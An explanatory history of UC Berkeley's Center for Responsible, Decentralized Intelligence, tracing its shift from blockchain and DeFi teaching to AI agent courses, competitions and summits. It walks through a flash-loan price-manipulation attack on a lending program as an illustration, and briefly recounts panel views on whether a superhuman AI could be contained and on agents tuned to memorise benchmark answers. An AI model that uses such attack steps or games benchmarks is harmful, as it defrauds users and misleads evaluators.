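# The Berkeley Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence: founding, mission and history

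## What the center is, who founded it and where it sits in the university

The Berkeley Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence (RDI) is a research and teaching center at the University of California, Berkeley. Its co-directors are Dawn Song, a computer scientist who works on security and AI, and Christine Parlour, a finance professor at the university's Haas School of Business. The center began around autumn 2021 with courses on blockchains and the financial services that run on them. By 2026, still under the same name, it was best known for its courses, conferences and research on AI agents and their safety.

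### The basic ideas

Decentralization means designing a system so that no single party controls it. An ordinary bank account is centralized because the bank keeps the record and the customer has to trust the bank. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, made the political case for decentralization at a 2025 Berkeley event that RDI co-hosted. "We don't want a highly centralized system from which there is no escape," he said, according to *Building Responsible Decentralized AI*, an account of the panel. Juan Benet, the founder of the software company Protocol Labs, warned that if anyone can get hold of a very powerful AI system, an attacker can too. Despite his background in open-source software, he leaned towards closed development for the most advanced systems.

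A blockchain is a record that many computers keep and agree on without a central keeper. To make a payment, a user broadcasts it to the network. Some of the computers (miners or validators, depending on the system) gather recent payments into a block and fix their order. The others check the block and add it to their copies of the record. Bitcoin was the first widely adopted system to let people send money this way without an intermediary, as Zhou, Xiong and colleagues recount in *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on blockchain finance that Song co-wrote.

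Ethereum and similar blockchains also run programs called smart contracts. Zhou and colleagues describe such a system as a function *T* that takes the current state *s* (everyone's balances and the programs' data) and a transaction *tx*, and returns a new state, *s′ = T(s, tx)*. Every computer can run the same function on the same inputs, so they all get the same result. A transaction may contain many steps, and it is atomic, meaning that either all of the steps take effect or none do.

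Decentralized finance, or DeFi, uses these programs instead of banks and brokers for lending, trading and other financial services. It was near its height when the center started. Zhou and colleagues put the peak value of the assets in DeFi programs at more than $253 billion, on December 2, 2021. Web3, a looser term popular around the same time, refers to internet services that run on blockchains, including DeFi. Both use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement true without revealing anything else. For example, a payer can prove that an account holds enough to cover a payment without disclosing the balance.

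"Decentralized intelligence" applies the same idea to AI. Song discussed the phrase on a podcast in December 2022, and the host, Krohn, summarized the conversation in *Responsible Decentralized Intelligence* (2022) as one about how machine learning relates to blockchains and to three privacy techniques. Federated learning trains a single model on data that stays on many separate devices. Differential privacy adds measured noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person, and homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data. The program for one of RDI's summits, as reproduced by cryptoevents.global, also included open-source models and a "democratic and decentralized process for AI governance and alignment". The phrase therefore covers two fairly different goals, distributing the technology behind AI and sharing the power to decide what AI does.

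An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The model picks an action, receives the result, and picks the next action, until it finishes the task or stops. The center usually calls this field "agentic AI." Agents don't require a blockchain, and most run on models that a single company controls. They relate to the center's older work mainly through security, since an agent that can move money or change code can do damage if it has a flaw or someone tricks it.

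### Dating the founding

The earliest public event in the center's history was a massive open online course (MOOC) on decentralized finance (DeFi). On September 3, 2021, Kwan (2021) reported in *UC Berkeley Launches Defi MOOC to Students and Opens to The Public* that Berkeley was opening 16 weeks of DeFi lectures to anyone. Song had been teaching the subject on campus for some time, and UC Berkeley's page for a fall 2018 blockchain class lists Song and three postdoctoral researchers.

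On February 2, 2022, five months after the course opened, the Algorand Foundation (2022), which supports the Algorand blockchain, announced a partnership with RDI to help develop certification courses in blockchain and DeFi. In the announcement, RDI's deputy director, Jocelyn Weber Phipps, spoke of "our new Berkeley RDI Center's efforts" and gave two examples, the DeFi course and a startup program called the Berkeley Blockchain Xcelerator.

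The second example makes the center's founding harder to date. The Berkeley Blockchain Xcelerator's 2024 event page, *Blockchain Innovation Forum in Berkeley*, gives a count of the program's startup teams since 2019. By early 2022, then, RDI was describing at least one older activity as its own, and the same could be true of the course. The course's opening in September 2021 shows that the people were at work by then, but not that the center formally existed.

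Two other records offer weak evidence about the date. CoinDesk's *Top Blockchain University* (2021), a November 22 profile of Berkeley's blockchain work, covers the Xcelerator, a student group and a research initiative at Haas, but does not mention RDI. The center may not have announced itself yet, or the reporter may have missed it. *Building Responsible Decentralized AI* dates the center's role in the field from "Fall 2021". That is the most direct statement of a starting date, but it was written more than three years later, in a closing line about the event's hosts, and may repeat the center's own account.

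Searches have found no charter or launch announcement, so the founding date has to be inferred from these records. Autumn 2021 is a reasonable date for the start of the work, and the center was using its name publicly by February 2022. By August 2022 it also had affiliates abroad. *SoK* lists RDI as a second affiliation for four researchers at Imperial College London, the Technical University of Munich and University College London.

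The Algorand partnership also grew into a larger project. In an undated notice, the Algorand Foundation describes a joint center of RDI and Imperial College London for research on increasing blockchain capacity, privacy, responsible DeFi, and regulatory compliance. The foundation's funding was also meant to support existing blockchain courses at Berkeley and the development of new ones, on campus and online.

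### The directors, and why three disciplines

None of these records names a founder, but they do identify two co-directors. Krohn listed Song as co-director in December 2022. The program of the April 2024 forum lists Parlour under RDI's name, and Berkeley RDI's *The 3rd Annual Summit on Decentralization and AI*, a slide deck for sponsors of an August 2025 event, lists Parlour as co-director. The idea that the two founded the center together is only an inference from these roles.

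Song joined the Berkeley faculty in 2007 and became known for her work in computer security. *Dawn Song*, a profile by the research funder Schmidt Sciences, lists her interests as AI safety and security, agentic AI, deep learning, privacy and decentralization technology, and includes a MacArthur Fellowship among her awards. She has also founded companies, and she took a post at Meta in June 2026.

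Parlour came to the subject from economics and received her doctorate from Queen's University in Canada in 1995. Luohan Academy's *Christine Parlour* lists her as the Sylvan C. Coleman Chair of Finance and Accounting at Haas, and her fields as financial technology, digital payments, credit markets, banking and market microstructure. Microstructure is the study of how a market's detailed rules, such as who may see an order, who trades first and what a trade costs, affect its prices. According to the World Economic Forum's *Christine Parlour*, her recent research covers changes in the payments system and their effects on bank balance sheets.

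A typical DeFi attack shows why someone would want both kinds of expertise in one center. Suppose a lending program accepts a little-traded token as collateral and looks up the token's price on one small exchange.

1. The attacker takes out a flash loan, a very large loan that needs no collateral because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. If the repayment fails, atomicity undoes the loan as well.
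2. With the borrowed money, the attacker buys the token on the small exchange and pushes its price far up.
3. The attacker deposits some of the tokens with the lending program, which reads the inflated price and lends much more than the tokens are worth.
4. The attacker repays the flash loan, abandons the collateral and keeps the difference.

Every program in this story may have run exactly as written. A security researcher looking for coding errors might find none, while an economist would recognize the manipulated price at once but perhaps not the mechanism that let someone borrow a huge sum for a single transaction. Zhou and colleagues also point out that design flaws in a DeFi service can look more like market manipulation than an ordinary software vulnerability. Attacks on price feeds were the most common type among the 181 real incidents they studied, at 15 percent, but few of the 77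 academic papers they reviewed dealt with such attacks. Total losses from April 2018 to April 2022 were at least $3.24 billion.

The DeFi course was based on the same reasoning. Kwan reported that its stated purpose was to bring together students and experts from computer science and finance.

The field also involves law, because somebody has to decide what counts as a crime and who is responsible when no company runs the service. Some of the money behind the attacks in *SoK* came through Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of funds and that was under US sanctions. The joint center with Imperial College took up the question of how to apply privacy rules, such as Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, to a peer-to-peer system. The regulation gives people a right to have personal data erased and is written for cases where an identifiable party controls the data. A public blockchain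 has no such party, and its design makes old records very hard to remove.

The evidence for law's role in the center is weaker than for the other two fields. UC Berkeley's *Operations & Partnerships Specialist (6298U)* (2025), a staff job notice, describes RDI as including "faculty and students from computer science, finance/economics, and law" and lists exploring legal frameworks among the center's aims. But the notice names no law faculty, and neither co-director is a law professor.

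The 2025 sponsor slides list "18 faculty from across UC Berkeley & global affiliates". It is unclear whether the 18 include the affiliates abroad, but the group is small either way, since Berkeley's Academic Senate has roughly 1,600 faculty. Professors usually belong to a center like this in addition to holding their main post.

### Its place on campus

RDI calls itself campus-wide, and the university uses the same term in its job notices. The staff notice of October 2025 places a one-year contract job in the center, under the deputy director, with no college or department in between. UC Berkeley's *RDI Specialist (6297U)*, a notice from September 2024, offered another one-year contract, at 15 percent of full time.

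UC Berkeley's *Assistant Project Scientist* (2025), a notice for a post in AI safety, appeared under the heading of the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences (EECS), followed by RDI's name, with Song as the contact. The most likely reason is that Song belongs to EECS, which already has the means to make academic appointments. The notice is good evidence that RDI and EECS work together, but weak evidence that RDI is a unit of EECS, particularly as the other co-director works in the business school.

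The College of Engineering shares EECS with the College of Computing, Data Science, and Society (CDSS), and the department's faculty hold joint appointments in both colleges, according to UC Berkeley's recruitment profile *Dean, College of Engineering* (2025). According to the same profile, much of the department is expected to move into the Gateway, the new CDSS building.

CDSS became a college only after the center was founded. BigDATAwire's *UC Berkeley Envisions a Data-driven Future with New College of Computing* (2023) reports that the Regents, the university's governing board, voted on May 18, 2023 to turn the existing division into Berkeley's first new college in over 50 years. Phipps had described RDI as new more than a year earlier, when CDSS was still a division. The article's list of what the college would contain includes several research institutes but not RDI. The list also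 omits EECS, so RDI's absence is weak evidence that it sits outside the college.

Parlour is the center's link to Haas. Haas also had its own blockchain program, the Berkeley Haas Blockchain Initiative, which gave faculty and students research grants funded by the payments company Ripple, according to CoinDesk. In late 2021, blockchain activity at Berkeley thus included the Haas initiative, a startup program, a student group and Song's teaching in EECS. A campus-wide center made sense in that setting, and RDI, the Xcelerator and the student group jointly hosted the 2024 forum.

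More recently the center has had visible support from university leaders. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Summit*, the event page for its August 2026 conference, lists the CDSS dean, Jennifer Chayes, and Berkeley's chancellor, Rich Lyons, as speakers. The list doesn't establish whether the center belongs to CDSS or is campus-wide, because a dean may speak at a conference without having authority over its organizers, and a chancellor could speak at an event run by either kind of center. The page also lists a second host, the Responsible Decentralized Intelligence Foundation, but does not explain how it relates to the center.

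These job notices, slides and event pages do not show whether Song and Parlour formally report to a dean, the campus research office or someone else. They also do not show whether RDI is an organized research unit, the University of California's official category for research centers outside the departments.

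## How the center has stated its mission, 2021 to 2026

In nearly every version of its mission statement, RDI promises to support a "responsible digital economy" by advancing the science and technology of a particular field. That field changed from Web3 to AI agents between 2021 and 2026, but the old and new versions were both in circulation for a long time.

### The wording in order of date

The earliest version of the mission statement is probably the one on *The Future of DeFi Fireside Chats*, the podcast page for the center's DeFi course. It gives the center's field as "decentralization and web3". The page is undated and doesn't mention AI.

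By December 2022, the center's stated mission had a third term. Song told Krohn that the center worked on Web3, decentralization and "decentralized intelligence", though she still introduced it as a blockchain and Web3 center. The staff notice that UC Berkeley posted in September 2024 no longer mentions Web3 and lists only decentralization and decentralized intelligence, as does Berkeley RDI's *Summit on Decentralization & AI* (2025), the slide deck for that year's sponsors.

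By then, the center had started to put AI in the titles of its events, sometimes without adding it to the descriptions. The page for Berkeley RDI's *Future of Decentralization, AI, and Computing Summit* (2023) describes the event's purpose as discussing "the future of decentralization and computing".

In April 2025, UC Berkeley's *Alumni & External Relations Specialist 3 (6299U)*, another staff notice, returned to earlier wording, describing RDI as a "new" initiative and giving its field as "web3, decentralization". Someone probably copied an old notice rather than deciding to bring Web3 back. All three staff notices also contain a line about RDI as a global "hub and platform", which Phipps, the deputy director, had used almost word for word in the Algorand Foundation's announcement of February 2022. The date on a notice is therefore a poor guide to when its text was written.

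AI agents became the main subject of the center's mission sentence in a research notice of October 2025, and of most of what the center published about itself in 2026. Berkeley RDI promises only news of agentic AI in its newsletter, *Agentic AI Weekly*, which has over 62,000 subscribers. That promise describes the newsletter rather than the whole center, but far more people probably read it than read the job notices. Berkeley RDI says on its page for the August 2026 summit that it hopes agentic AI will "empower individuals" and be robust, safe and socially beneficial. Decentralization appears on that page only in the names of the two hosts.

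The meaning of "trust" changed as well. In 2022 Song explained decentralization as a way to build systems "without relying on central trust". The August 12, 2026 issue of Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* calls trust a prerequisite for using autonomous agents. Here people need good reason to trust the agent itself, and decentralization doesn't provide it, since an agent running on many independent computers can still do the wrong thing.

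### Two notices from October 2025

The overlap between old and new is clearest in two job notices that UC Berkeley posted in October 2025. The first, posted on October 10, was for a researcher in EECS to study AI safety in systems where several agents interact. The second, *Operations & Partnerships Specialist (6298U)* (2025), posted on October 14, was for someone to run events and look after the center's outside contacts. Both open with a description of RDI.

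| | Research post | Staff post |
|---|---|---|
| Field | AI and agentic AI | Decentralization and decentralized intelligence |
| Research areas | Foundations, safety and uses of agentic AI; AI for cybersecurity; AI for writing secure code; decentralization technologies last | Scalability, usability, provable security, auditable privacy, incentives, stability, decentralized governance, guidance on regulation |
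| Teaching | Courses on AI agents with over 32,000 registered learners | A DeFi course with thousands of students from over 30 countries |
| Disciplines named | None | Computer science, finance and economics, law |
| Open-source commitment | None | Yes |

The staff description is almost the same as the one from September 2024. It still uses the future tense for the center, by then about four years old, which "will support" research, education and entrepreneurship. The notice also presents Berkeley's first place for blockchain among US universities as recent recognition, although Krohn had mentioned the same ranking in December 2022. The description at the top never uses the term "AI", but the updated list of duties further down includes possible research on "AI and decentralization".

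The research post was meant for people with doctorates in AI safety or security, and Song was the contact. That probably explains why its listing described the center's current research, while the listing for the events job kept a standard paragraph.

Together the notices are good evidence that by October 2025 people recruiting researchers for RDI presented it as an AI center, and that the older description was still in use in some places. They are not evidence of a formal decision to change the mission, and searches have found no revised charter or announcement by the directors that would be. The staff notice is equally weak evidence that decentralization still came first, because it may contain an old paragraph that nobody updated. The research post's list still included decentralization, at the end.

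### What "responsible" means

RDI explains what it means by "responsible" in the staff notices. It commits to studying how decentralized systems affect society and to helping ensure that people use them in ways that protect the welfare of individuals and society. It also lists privacy, fairness, inclusiveness, ethics and a level playing field for innovators, and promises to work on legal frameworks that allow for both innovation and compliance with regulation. Song told Krohn that responsible use was the center's "number one goal". She gave examples of misuse from both of the center's fields: fake videos and fake news from AI, and scams and attacks from Web3.

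Some of these aims can conflict. Regulators may want to see transactions that users want to hide, which is presumably why the research list includes "auditable" privacy, meaning privacy that still allows some form of inspection. Fairness can also conflict with privacy, as in a project that Song described to Krohn. Meta wanted to know whether its AI models treated Instagram users of different races and genders fairly. Measuring this requires knowing the users' race and gender, which Meta was not supposed to learn. Oasis Labs, a company Song founded, helped build a way around the problem.

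Users who agreed to take part answered a survey run by an independent operator. The system then used secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without any of them seeing the underlying data. In a simple version, a user's answer is a number *x*, say 1 for yes and 0 for no. The user's device picks two random numbers, *r₁* and *r₂*, and computes *r₃ = x − r₁ − r₂*, with all arithmetic done modulo a large number. It sends each of these three numbers to a different server. Each number looks random by itself. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all the users. When the servers combine their totals, the random parts cancel and the number of yes answers remains.

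If all three servers collude, they can recover every answer, so the designers have to assume that an attacker controls no more than a certain number of them. The Meta project also used zero-knowledge proofs to check that inputs were within a valid range, and differential privacy to protect the published result. Song said that designing the algorithm took a small fraction of the time and building a working system took most of it. RDI was therefore developing a platform to make such systems easier to build.

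The research notice of October 2025 has no such account of responsibility. It keeps the phrase "responsible digital economy" and lists AI safety and security as a research area, but it leaves out law and fairness. "Responsible" was easier to apply to AI agents than "decentralized," the other adjective in the center's name.

The staff notices also say that work RDI funds will "in general" be in the public domain as publications and open-source code, in the spirit of Web3. "Public domain" is used loosely here, since most open-source code remains under copyright and its authors license it to others. The promise allows exceptions and does not cover everything the center's faculty do. For example, Song's research group at Berkeley began work on a privacy tool for databases that Oasis Labs was turning into a commercial product by 2022.

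### The case for decentralized AI

RDI's case for combining decentralization with AI starts with the concern that if a few companies run the most capable systems, they decide what those systems do for everyone else. Drawing on more than two decades of security research, Song also argues that a system that doesn't depend on one trusted party can keep working correctly after an attacker has taken over some of the parties.

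The center's practical proposal is an open "stack", meaning every layer of technology needed to build and use AI. Berkeley RDI's *Summit on Responsible Decentralized Intelligence 2024* (2024) sets out four parts:

- computing infrastructure that many parties share, with ways to check where data came from and whether a computer ran the model it was supposed to run
- open-source data, models and tools
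- personal AI that keeps its user's data private
- a democratic process for governing AI and deciding which values it should follow

Opening only one layer would not achieve much. Users of a freely available model still depend on a few cloud companies if nobody else has the chips to run it, and the owner of a closed model still makes all the choices about training even if the model runs on a shared network.

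Song has also argued that individual users should control the autonomous agents acting for them. She told Krohn this in 2022, well before the center made agents its main subject, and said that "top tech companies" should not control all of this intelligence. In 2025, according to *Building Responsible Decentralized AI*, she called for agents that serve their users "instead of the companies that create them", and said that companies were training models to maximize revenue.

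However, the security argument covers only attackers who break into a system from outside or corrupt some of the people running it. It leaves out users who are entitled to run the system but want to do harm with it, and who benefit if nobody can switch off a powerful model.

### d/acc Day

This gap was the central topic of a debate at Berkeley on March 13, 2025, during d/acc Day, which RDI co-hosted. Buterin's term d/acc stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explains it as speeding up defensive technologies more than offensive ones, without giving more power to central authorities. His examples include air filters, vaccines that anyone can make from published instructions, and secure software.

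There is little evidence of what the panelists said. The organizers' page, ETHSF's *d/acc day @ UC Berkeley* (2025), advertised a livestream, but searches have found no recording. The only detailed account is a blog post, *Building Responsible Decentralized AI*, which places Benet on the panel. Berkeley RDI's *d/acc day @ UC Berkeley* (2025) lists a half-hour panel with Song and Buterin, and lists Benet only for a later talk on neurotechnology. He may have joined the panel late, or the blogger may have merged two sessions.

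In that account, Benet thought openness had the benefits of spreading capabilities around the world and reducing the unfair advantage of whoever develops them first. But his fear of well-armed attackers outweighed these benefits, and he thought the risks of fully open development included human extinction. He didn't think closed development was safe either. A small group could exploit its lead, countries could race each other, and he doubted that anyone could contain a superhuman system on today's "barely functioning internet". His argument against releasing everything is therefore much stronger than his argument for closed development.

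Buterin had addressed much the same problem in his essay two months earlier, criticizing "decentralized AI" enthusiasts who pay too little attention to defense. He argued that where attacking is easier than defending, decentralizing power leads either to catastrophe or to a strongman who offers protection and then stays in power. He was just as critical of central control in the name of safety, because the danger often comes from the central authority itself. On the panel he gave the example of facial recognition, which has made protest much riskier in authoritarian countries. He thought decentralization was likely to turn out well only if defense improved along with it.

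He also accepted that this might take too long. If AI risk is high and very capable systems are perhaps five years away, he would start with legal liability, mainly for users but also for those who build and deploy AI, and perhaps for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies each signed an approval every week. The same approval would cover every device, so no government could quietly exempt its own military.

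This is an odd proposal from an advocate of decentralization, because any one of the three bodies could halt all of that hardware by refusing to sign. Buterin presents it as a stopgap. He expects a laptop to be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today in about five years, and the defenses have to be ready by then.

Song told the panel that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the near term. She proposed building one of those defenses by having AI write software together with a specification (an exact statement of what the program must do) and a mathematical proof that the program meets it.

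Suppose a program moves an amount *a* from one account to another. The specification might require that the payer has at least *a* and that the total of all balances stays the same. A carelessly written program reads both balances, saves the payer's balance minus *a*, and then saves the payee's balance plus *a*. It passes ordinary tests, but if someone pays themselves, the second save overwrites the first and the account gains *a*. Any attempt to prove the program correct fails on that case, because the total has changed. But a proof covers only what the specification requires, so if nobody thought to require the owner's approval, a program that lets anyone move anyone's money could still be proved correct.

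Better software would remove some of the targets that worried Benet, but it would do little about the other two routes to disaster in Buterin's essay, engineered diseases and mass persuasion. It also doesn't settle whether developers should release the most capable models, and the blog post gives no answer from Song on that question. At the August 2026 summit, she said that nobody can make models better at coding without also making them better at cyberattack and defense. If so, a developer can't release an excellent open coding model without also releasing its hacking skills, which makes full openness harder to defend.

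Buterin and RDI also differ over AI agents. Buterin wants AI to be a tool that people direct closely, and told the panel that creating "independent life forms" was not necessarily the best goal. Song accepts autonomous agents and cares most about whose interests they serve. By October the center had put agentic AI first in its research notice, which is closer to Song's view than to Buterin's.

Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported in June that Meta Superintelligence Labs was hiring Song and two other founders of the security startup Virtue AI. According to an internal memo, the purpose was to keep Meta's increasingly capable agents safe and trustworthy. By August the center's newsletter listed her as both the center's co-director and a vice president of AI research at Meta, one of the large technology companies whose control over AI she had warned about.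 Her argument about incentives still applies to Meta as much as to any other company. The same newsletter reported that Meta had released Muse Glimmer, a model for agents that people can download and run on their own hardware. Users can choose where the agent runs, but Meta decided what to train the model for.

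## Courses, startup program and conferences

RDI began teaching the public about AI agents in September 2024, a year before the earliest known version of its mission statement that puts agents first. Its courses and events are therefore a better guide to when it shifted toward agents than its descriptions of itself. Nearly all the enrollment and attendance figures come from the center or Song, and few have outside confirmation.

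### Blockchain courses

The fall 2021 DeFi course covered smart contracts, privacy and security, among other topics. *DeFi MOOC*, its entry in useWeb3's directory of blockchain courses, lists it as suitable for beginners. According to Berkeley RDI, Song hosted the course's fireside chats with Arthur Gervais, a blockchain security researcher. Song announced on Twitter that over 1,400 students had enrolled, and Kwan reported the figure on September 3. The final number was probably higher, since the term had barely begun.

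The center's next new subject was zero-knowledge proofs. *CESC ‘22* (Nikolaenko, 2022) reports that Song announced a course at a workshop on October 30, 2022, to start the following January. Its five teachers were Song, Dan Boneh of Stanford, Shafi Goldwasser of Berkeley, Justin Thaler and Yupeng Zhang. Goldwasser had helped invent zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s, and Zhang had taught a Berkeley class on blockchains in fall 2018 (Zhang, *Teaching*). *Berkeley ZKP MOOC 2023 Spring*, a set of lecture notes by erhant, shows that the course covered ways of constructing the proofs, software tools for applying them to different computations, and their uses on blockchains and elsewhere.

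One of the oldest examples of such a proof uses a very large number *N* that is the product of two secret primes. Nobody knows a fast way to find square roots modulo *N* without those primes. The prover knows a number *x* whose square is *y* modulo *N*, and wants to convince a verifier of this without revealing *x*.

1. The prover picks a random number *r* and sends its square, *s = r²*, modulo *N*.
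2. The verifier flips a coin. On heads the verifier asks for *r*, and on tails for *r* times *x*.
3. The verifier squares the answer. It should equal *s* on heads, and *s* times *y* on tails.

Anyone who could answer both questions could divide one answer by the other and get *x*. So a cheat who doesn't know *x* can prepare for only one side of the coin, and gets caught at least half the time. After 20 rounds, the chance of not being caught is less than one in a million. The verifier learns nothing about *x*, because each answer looks like a random number.

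On a blockchain, thousands of computers would each have to hold this conversation with the prover. Practical systems avoid that by computing the "coin flips" from the prover's own messages, so that the prover can publish a single proof for everyone to check. Producing the proof can take a lot of computation. At the October workshop, the blockchain company Celo demonstrated a system that took about an hour on a 256-core machine to produce each proof, which a web app could then check.

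The center also held a zero-knowledge hackathon in spring 2023, but searches have found no figures for either the hackathon or the course.

### Courses on AI agents

The fall 2024 course was about large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, and the agents built on them. Song developed it with a research scientist at Google DeepMind and arranged for a dozen guest speakers, according to ACTION (2024), a research institute on AI and cybersecurity where Song is one of the lead investigators. The list in Huang's course notes shows that the lectures started with how language models reason and a short history of agents, then covered tools for building agents and the use of agents in software development and office work.

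A more technical sequel followed in spring 2025. Huang lists lectures by Jason Weston on models that improve themselves, Charles Sutton on using AI to find security flaws, and Thomas Hubert on AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in a form a computer can check. Song proposed a similar approach for software at d/acc Day that spring.

The third course, Agentic AI, began on September 15, 2025. Its speakers included Noam Brown of OpenAI, who spoke on multi-agent systems, and Song, who spoke on agent safety and security. Brown had earlier spoken at one of the center's decentralization summits. None of the lecture titles in the three courses mentions blockchains.

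The fall 2025 program also spent more time on testing. Huang lists one lecture on evaluating agents and another, by Sida Wang, on noise in benchmarks, the standard task sets researchers use to compare AI systems. If an agent solves a fraction *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 500 tasks and a score of 60 percent, that is about 2.2 percentage points, so another agent's score of 62 percent on a similar test may be higher only by chance.

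In June 2025, the center put the number of learners at about 25,000 in a post on the forum Hacker News, *Agentic AI Summit 8/2 UC Berkeley* (rdi_berkeley, 2025). It repeated that figure when it advertised the third course in September. The number was given as over 32,000 in the research job notice of October 2025, and by January 2026 the center reported about 40,000.

The later figures are far higher than the 1,400 students of 2021, but that was an early count for one DeFi course, while the later ones are running totals for a series. The later figures also count registrations, and searches have found no figures for how many people finished. Even so, 25,000 registrations in the first year or so is strong evidence that the topic of agents brought the center a much larger audience than it had before.

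### The AgentX–AgentBeats competition

The center held a competition for these learners called AgentX–AgentBeats. Berkeley RDI's *AgentX*, the page for an information session, describes two phases, in which participants first build benchmarks for agents and then build agents that do well on them. The organizers call the benchmarks "green agents" and the competing agents "purple agents".

Normally each benchmark comes with its own software, and developers have to adapt their agent to every one. Here the benchmark is itself an agent, called the green agent, which gives tasks to the agent being tested, called the purple agent, and scores the results. In a customer-service test, for example, the green agent might play a customer who wants to change a flight, give the purple agent access to a mock booking system, and then check whether the right booking was changed. A purple agent that can communicate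 with one green agent can in principle communicate with any other, which makes it easier to test the same agent on many kinds of work.

Over 1,300 teams had joined by January 2026, when Berkeley RDI was advertising more than $1 million in prizes, cloud credits and other resources. The second phase, due to start on February 23, ran in rounds that each covered a few kinds of agent. Berkeley RDI planned three rounds, with tracks including agent safety, cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, and later added a fourth round for general-purpose agents.

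Entrants who know a benchmark in advance can tune an agent to it, or even store the answers, without making the agent more capable. To discourage this, the rules of the last round required each entrant to run the same agent on at least five benchmarks from at least three categories. The options included Minecraft and CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Berkeley RDI told entrants that a strong entry should work without special code or lookup tables for particular tests. Judges also considered what the agent cost to run.

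In June, Berkeley RDI counted over 3,400 people who had taken part in the second phase. The first-phase figure is for teams, so comparing the two doesn't show whether participation rose or fell. The center also organized *AgentCTF × AgentXploit* (2026), a contest for agents that find and exploit known security flaws in other software, including other agents.

### The Xcelerator

The startup program, the Berkeley Blockchain Xcelerator, is older than RDI. According to Berkeley Blockchain Hub, an online guide for students, three other campus bodies launched it in January 2019: the Haas School of Business, the Sutardja Center for Entrepreneurship & Technology in the College of Engineering, and the student club Blockchain at Berkeley. The program was "non-dilutive", meaning it didn't take a share of the companies it helped.

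RDI was closely involved in the program by November 2022, when the fifth group of startups presented to investors at the center's conference. In April 2024 the seventh group did so at a forum that RDI co-hosted in downtown Berkeley. Parlour spoke there about blockchains in traditional finance, alongside executives from Visa and the investment firm Franklin Templeton.

At that point the Berkeley Blockchain Xcelerator claimed to have worked with 110 teams, which had gone on to raise over $650 million. An earlier, undated count in the student guide was over 65 companies and $200 million. These totals are weak evidence of what the program achieved. Investors were investing heavily in blockchain companies in 2021 and early 2022, some of these teams would have found backers anyway, and a few large deals could make up most of the sum.

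In February 2026 Berkeley RDI invited applications for the "Berkeley Xcelerator", without "Blockchain" in the name. The program was for early-stage startups working on AI agents, and founders didn't need a connection to the university. Google Cloud, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the cloud company Nebius offered credits for computing or to use their models.

Berkeley RDI announced eight startups in May and described none of them as a blockchain company. Narada AI automates office work, and Nimblemind builds agents for healthcare data. AgntID controls what agents may access, while ArmorIQ checks an agent's intended action against a policy before the agent acts. Security problems like these connect the center's older and newer work.

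It is unclear whether this is a new program or the 2019 program under a shorter name. The center's February and May newsletters describe it without mentioning the earlier program, its seven groups of startups or its founding organizations. This startup program for AI agents carried RDI's own name, whereas two years earlier RDI had co-hosted one for blockchains.

### Conferences from 2022 to 2026

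The center's conferences went through three subjects: blockchains alone, blockchains combined with AI, and AI agents. The attendance figures are all its own.

| Date | Event | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 31 to November 1, 2022 | Crypto Economics Security Conference, Berkeley | No figure found | No figure found |
| August 2023 | Summit on decentralization and AI, Berkeley | Over 1,000 | Over 8,000 livestream views |
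| August 6, 2024 | Summit on decentralization and AI, New York | Over 500 | "Many thousands" of viewers |
| August 2, 2025 | Agentic AI Summit, Berkeley | Over 2,000 | Over 40,000 participants |
| August 3, 2025 | Summit on decentralization and AI, Berkeley | No figure found | No figure found |
| August 1 to 2, 2026 | Agentic AI Summit, Berkeley | About 5,000 | About 100,000 viewers |

The 2022 conference was mainly for researchers, who submitted over 170 papers. Berkeley RDI's *Crypto Economics Security Conference (CESC)* (2022) lists the main topics as economics, security, privacy, decentralized finance and the governance of organizations that run on blockchains. "Decentralized intelligence" appears only in a final list of other welcome topics. Registration was free, and everyone who attended was to receive an NFT, a unique token recorded on a blockchain. The page reports over 600 participants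 for earlier editions.

From 2023, the center's summits covered how AI and decentralization could help each other. Speakers in the first two years included researchers from OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, as well as founders of blockchain companies. One of these founders was Ben Fielding, co-founder of Gensyn, which connects computers owned by different people to train AI models.

In-person attendance halved between 2023 and 2024, but this is poor evidence of falling interest because the 2024 summit took place at Cornell Tech, far from the center's home campus. Berkeley RDI's *Summit on Responsible Decentralized Intelligence* (2024) also states that seats were limited and that the venue's security rules required advance approval.

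### August 2 to 6, 2025

Three events at Berkeley covered all of the center's subjects over five days in August 2025. The first Agentic AI Summit, on Saturday, August 2, offered talks, panels and technical workshops. Its featured speakers included the investor Vinod Khosla and Matei Zaharia, a co-founder of the data company Databricks. The third summit on decentralization and AI followed on Sunday, with a program on building an open AI stack. From Monday to Wednesday, RDI hosted the Science of Blockchain Conference, organized with Stanford's blockchain center and a university research group called the Initiative for Cryptocurrencies and Contracts. It covered blockchain protocols, cryptography and the economics of crypto.

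The week's events covered agents that write software, then networks for training AI without a central owner, and finally the blockchains such networks might use. The center seems to have expected different audiences for these events. It promoted the agent summit as a follow-up to its online courses. As it had done before, it scheduled the decentralization summit just before the blockchain conference so researchers coming for one could attend both.

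The week is good evidence that the center kept working on blockchains after it took up agents, and also evidence that agents had quickly become the bigger attraction. The first agent summit drew about twice as many people as the best-attended decentralization summit. Berkeley RDI had offered sponsors access to more than 1,000 people at the decentralization summit held the following day, but that was a forecast that included workshops and neighboring events, and searches have found no attendance figure. Berkeley RDI's *Summit on Decentralization & AI 2025* (2025) predicted a "banner year" for the field.

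### The 2026 summit and after

In 2026 the agent summit grew to two days, with about 200 speakers on four stages. The early standard ticket price rose from $249 in February to $399 by May. The sessions covered coding agents, robotics, evaluation, AI safety and uses in business, finance and law, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Summit 2026* (2026). The center listed ten topics that it said had interested attendees most, starting with robotics and ending with AI safety, but it didn't say whether the list was a ranking.

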